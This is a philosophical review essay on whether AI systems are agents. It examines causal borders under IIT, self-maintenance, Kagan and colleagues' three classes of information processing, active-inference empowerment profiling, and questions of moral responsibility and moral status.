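*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* includes a table that rates systems on how they generate actions, represent the outcomes of those actions, and adapt. A thermostat reacts to the current temperature but doesn't represent outcomes or adapt. A language model generates responses from the conversation so far and adapts to that conversation, but is said to represent only correlations between prompts and responses. Humans can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently, and can change how they learn. The ratings come from argument and earlier literature, not from tests of these systems. The paper mainly argues that a group of agents working with people and tools can have abilities that its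 individual models lack, so a low rating for a model doesn't determine the rating of the larger system it belongs to.

An experimenter can test whether a system adapts by changing what its actions do. Suppose a program orders office supplies from a website, and the experimenter changes the button that completes an order so that it only saves a draft. After several orders fail to arrive, the program stores a note to use a different button, and later runs follow the note. The model's weights have not changed, but if the notes count as part of the program and a round is one run, the program's policy has adapted to a change in what its actions achieve. It is then an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, and its goal is to complete orders. A version without notes might repeat the mistake in every run.

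The result is different for Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic information, which counts only information that a system needs to keep existing. Scrambling the notes would make the program worse at ordering supplies, but its files would stay on the disk. The notes would affect the program's survival only if its performance did, for example because its owner deleted programs that performed badly.

Whether an AI system maintains itself depends on whether copying software counts as self-maintenance. Hinrichs and colleagues measured inheritance from one program to the next in a "soup" of self-copying programs in a computer's memory, but gave the soup a score of zero for physical closure. They call this a structural zero, meaning that it follows from the kind of system rather than from a measurement. A program that repaired its own files would presumably get the same score, since it would not rebuild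 the hardware that stores them.

### The chip and the dispute about digital hardware

Under IIT, the candidate for agency is the chip rather than the program it runs, because the theory starts from physical elements that someone can observe and manipulate. IIT treats a program as a pattern in the states of those elements.

A chip has causal borders. One common type of memory cell contains two inverters, each of which sets the other to the opposite of its own state. This pair has a border for the same reason the copying pair does. The sceptic therefore has to claim that no border encloses anything like the AI system.

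Akbari and colleagues attribute to Giulio Tononi, Findlay and colleagues (2024) and others the view that AI systems lack the causal structure that consciousness requires. A simulation of the copying pair shows why someone who accepts IIT would think so. The computer stores the values of A and B in two memory cells. A processor reads the values, works out the next ones and writes them back. The two cells therefore affect each other only through the processor, which also runs the rest of the program. If an element's causal power can't count towards two units at once, as *Intrinsic units* requires, then the processor can't be part of both A and B. The border around the pair may therefore not exist anywhere on the chip, and the same would apply to a simulated brain. The objection depends on how the hardware works, since two silicon elements that copied each other directly would have the border.

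Functionalists can reply that the simulated pair has a causal structure too. If an experimenter changes the stored value of A, the value of B changes at the next simulated step. Every intervention on the original pair has a counterpart in the simulation that gives the same result. On this view, the processor that A and B share is as irrelevant as their shared power supply.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, see such disputes as disagreements about which level of description matters for consciousness. They distinguish five levels: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment. The functionalist reply concerns computation, while the argument from IIT concerns intrinsic causal structure. Their model's probability that current language models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to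 about 0.8, depending on the assumptions about the levels and the evidence. They present this range to show how much the assumptions matter, not as an empirical estimate.

The functionalist has another argument about autonomy. Albantakis and her colleagues calculated Φ for evolved agents that existed only as simulations on ordinary computers. If only the borders on a chip count, those agents didn't have the borders that the studies reported. A defender of IIT can consistently answer that the calculations describe what a physical network with that wiring would be like. But this would mean that the studies of simulated agents found only designs for autonomous systems.

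### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

The doubts about AI agency are often combined into one argument:

1. Agency requires autonomy.
2. Autonomy requires self-maintenance or causal borders.
3. Present AI systems lack these.
4. Therefore, present AI systems are not agents.

The first premise, that agency requires autonomy, is plausible if autonomy means working without outside control. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists autonomy in this sense as one of seven capacities, along with representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and learning. It counts a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty as a low-grade agent. But on this definition, the second premise, that autonomy requires self-maintenance, is false, because the vacuum cleaner can work alone without repairing itself. If autonomy instead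 means self-maintenance, the second premise is true by definition, but the first needs a defence.

*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a May 2026 symposium, describes the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran's criteria for agency. An agent must be an individual, have its own norms, and influence its surroundings in a way that isn't merely mutual. Outcomes matter to an agent, and it actively maintains itself through interaction with its environment. Language models lack this organisation, so he suggested that present AI is "intelligence without agency". *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* cites Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) for the idea that an agent in the full sense generates its own goals, but adopts a weaker definition that requires only autonomy in choosing the means.

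At the same symposium, Clémence Bergerot applied almost the same three conditions to reinforcement learning systems and reached the milder conclusion that they have some dimensions of agency to a limited degree. A learning program has a boundary, a goal and some influence, but its designers specify the first two. Barandiaran's verdict therefore depends both on the conditions and on whether a boundary or goal that someone else supplied counts.

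Barandiaran has a good argument that nothing matters to a system that has nothing to lose, but it is less clear that agency always requires something to matter to the agent. The program that orders office supplies can find a way round an obstacle whether or not it has anything to lose. Predicting its behaviour requires knowing its goal and how it adapts, and a functional definition covers both. Knowing these is not enough to determine whether failure is bad for the program.

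The second premise combines two largely independent requirements, a causal border and self-maintenance. The copying pair has a causal border but doesn't maintain itself. Under IIT 4.0, an animal that maintains itself might have no causal border of its own. People who defend one requirement often reject the other, so we can't count both groups as supporting the premise.

The third premise is secure for physical self-maintenance because the program doesn't produce the things it depends on. Factories make the chips, power stations run them, and technicians replace them. This is a better reason than the one Hinrichs and colleagues treat as decisive, that an operator can pause software without loss, because clinics can also freeze human embryos and thaw them years later. For causal borders, the third premise is secure only for a single pass. It is unknown whether a chip or a program with feedback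 has a large border. IIT's defenders have offered an argument about the design of digital hardware but have not done the calculation for a full-sized AI system.

#### Goals from outside

Formosa and colleagues reach the sceptical conclusion without relying on causal borders. They argue that current AI systems pursue objectives that their designers set in advance, do not engage with the world as embodied beings, and can't critically examine their own values. They hold that a language model can't develop self-respect, even if it produces the words "I respect myself". They compare current systems to people whose values come from strongly oppressive socialisation, except that the systems can't revise their values.

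The last of these abilities is too demanding a requirement for agency in general. Formosa and colleagues accept this, since they require critical reflection only for full autonomy and count a bacterium as a basic agent. But this makes their argument from pre-set goals harder to sustain, because the bacterium didn't choose its goal of survival either; evolution supplied it. They could answer that survival is the bacterium's own goal because it concerns the bacterium's continued existence, but their argument would then depend on self-maintenance rather than on whether a goal came from outside.

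At the symposium, Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whose biology and upbringing shape them too. Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, but they treat this as a fact about current systems and not as a limit on what an artificial agent could be.

Some of the sceptical case depends on descriptions that don't fit every system. Formosa and colleagues describe language models as unable to learn from experience in real time or to adapt to new contexts. That description fits a model with fixed weights and no record of earlier events, but it is much less accurate for a program that keeps notes and changes its behaviour because of them, even if those changes are modest compared with an animal's.

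### Two recent proposals

#### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues try to avoid the dispute by proposing a necessary condition for agency that should be acceptable under many definitions. They sort systems by what happens to the rule that turns input I into response R:

- Class I: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + noise. The system only scales its input, by a factor α that doesn't depend on that input, and has no memory.
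- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + noise. The system can transform its input in more complicated ways and have a memory, but the rule T stays the same.
- Class III: R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)] + noise, where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t)). The system's own response changes the rule for the next input, as specified by G.

According to Kagan and colleagues, only systems in Class III can be agents, though membership isn't enough to make something an agent.

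They simulated one device of each class: a simple thermostatic switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it), and a memristor with an additional mechanism that slowly adjusted its sensitivity. They fed each device a signal of rising frequency and estimated, over short overlapping periods, how strongly it responded. The switch's sensitivity stayed constant, the ordinary memristor's settled to a constant value, and the adaptive one's kept changing.

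The tests distinguish these three devices, but the classes are hard to apply more widely. Kagan and colleagues say that anyone who knows a Class I system's rule can recover its input from its output, apart from noise. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because it could be "on" at either 15° or 10°. But Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats in Class I, and they list "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on and off, in Class II.

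The boundary between Class II and Class III matters more for AI, and it again depends on what counts as a policy. A language model's weights are fixed while it is in use. If the conversation is the model's memory, the rule for using it never changes, and the model belongs in Class II. But the model's earlier replies also alter how it responds to the next message, and if that response is the rule, the model belongs in Class III. Kagan and colleagues don't classify language models, but they place recurrent neural networks in Class III. Many of those networks also have fixed weights in use, which would favour the second reading. Using the researchers' equations to classify a language model still requires deciding which quantities belong to the rule and which to the memory.

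#### Active-inference profiling

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose measuring agency with models from the free-energy tradition. They require that an agent's actions come from its own beliefs and desires, that the actions follow rationally from its model of the world, and that an observer can explain them by those internal states. All of these are explicit in an active-inference program. Its beliefs are probabilities for hidden states of the world, its desires are probabilities that favour certain observations, and it chooses actions that it predicts will bring the preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty.

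The worked example is a simulated animal in a T-shaped maze. Cheese is at one end of the crossbar and an electric shock at the other, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The animal can go left, go right, or go to a cue that shows where the cheese is. If it goes left or right, it stays there and keeps getting the same result. Wilson and colleagues measured agency using empowerment, which is how many outcomes an agent can reliably bring about.

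| Position | Outcomes the animal can distinguish by its choice | Empowerment in bits | Level of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2: the cue, or an unknown result at either end | 1 | Intermediate |
| Trapped at one end | 1 | 0 | Zero |
| After the cue | 3: cheese, shock, or the cue again | 1.585 | High |

At the start, left and right count as one option because each gives cheese half the time. Once the animal sees the cue, they count as two, so gaining information increases the animal's control.

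The example neatly shows how knowledge and control are related, but as a measure of agency, empowerment reflects the animal's situation at least as much as the animal. The same animal with the same program has intermediate agency at the start, high agency after the cue, and none while it is eating the cheese. The score also depends on how finely the model divides observations. In a standard software version of the maze, each action leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the beginning. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting only observations that the agent has preferences about. They also note that if the calculation took account of the animal's preferences over actions, an animal that loves cheese would always score zero, because it would only ever pursue the cheese.

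One argument about AI governance based on these levels is that systems with zero agency respond only to external controls such as physical barriers, while highly agentic systems require people to influence their preferences. The maze example doesn't support this as a general rule. A locked door would stop the animal at every level of agency, and a regulator who followed the rule would have to change the type of control twice in two moves.

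Wilson and colleagues intend the method for any AI system, but they didn't test it on a deployed one. A language model doesn't come with separate lists of beliefs and preferences, so researchers would first have to fit an active-inference model to its behaviour, and the profile would depend on how well that model fitted. Their third condition would also count against a system whose workings nobody understands, although an observer's lack of understanding seems a poor reason to deny that it acts.

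### Responsibility and moral status

Philosophers distinguish moral agents, whom others can hold responsible for what they do, from moral patients, whose interests others have a duty to consider. Formosa and colleagues use the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is a moral patient but not a moral agent, because torturing it would be wrong but nobody should blame it for stealing.

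On the standard view, a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and to understand moral requirements. A causal border provides neither ability, so finding a large border on a chip wouldn't show that the chip is responsible for anything. Self-maintenance doesn't provide them either, since bacteria maintain themselves and aren't morally responsible. A system that has no border and doesn't maintain itself can still be dangerous, as a driverless car can injure someone whatever its Φ.

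Operational autonomy matters more for the responsibility of the people involved. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless car must sometimes act too quickly to consult a human controller. Its makers therefore have to settle many questions before the journey. Adding a human supervisor may not restore control. Participants at the symposium doubted that formal oversight is enough, because people may gradually defer to a system that is usually right. If the system isn't an agent, it can't be blamed, but that doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among its makers, owners and users.

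Formosa and colleagues think an AI system could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. They follow the philosopher James Moor in distinguishing machines that merely have moral effects, such as a toaster that burns someone; machines with safety built into their design, such as a toaster with a warning light; machines that reason explicitly about moral principles; and full moral agents, such as adult humans. A future system of the third kind might weigh moral considerations across many new situations without being conscious. They suggest that it could have a limited kind of moral agency, but that nobody would owe it anything, because it could not experience the frustration of its interests. They accept that anyone who thinks moral deliberation requires consciousness will reject the example.

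Kagan and colleagues also deny that agency is enough for moral status, which they connect with conscious agency. Sebo distinguishes three kinds of agency. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour and adaptation, intentional agency adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency adds the ability to assess and revise them. He connects intentional and rational agency more closely with moral status and responsibility, and recommends asking which of these capacities a system has instead of whether it is "really" an agent.

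The one direct route from causal borders to moral status is through IIT. If the theory is right, a border of the relevant kind marks a conscious being, and its location would matter a great deal. But this requires IIT's claim about consciousness, which the search for autonomy did not need. Chandaria and colleagues write that wrongly treating AI systems as conscious may divert resources from humans and animals, while wrongly denying that they are conscious may cause suffering on a very large scale.

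Someone sure that AI systems could be moral patients would still have to decide how to count them. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once, on many chips. Chandaria and colleagues report that the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the model, the particular hardware, the thread of a single conversation, and a "virtual instance" that can continue from one conversation to the next. He thinks a user is usually talking to a virtual instance, but to the thread if several models take turns producing the replies.
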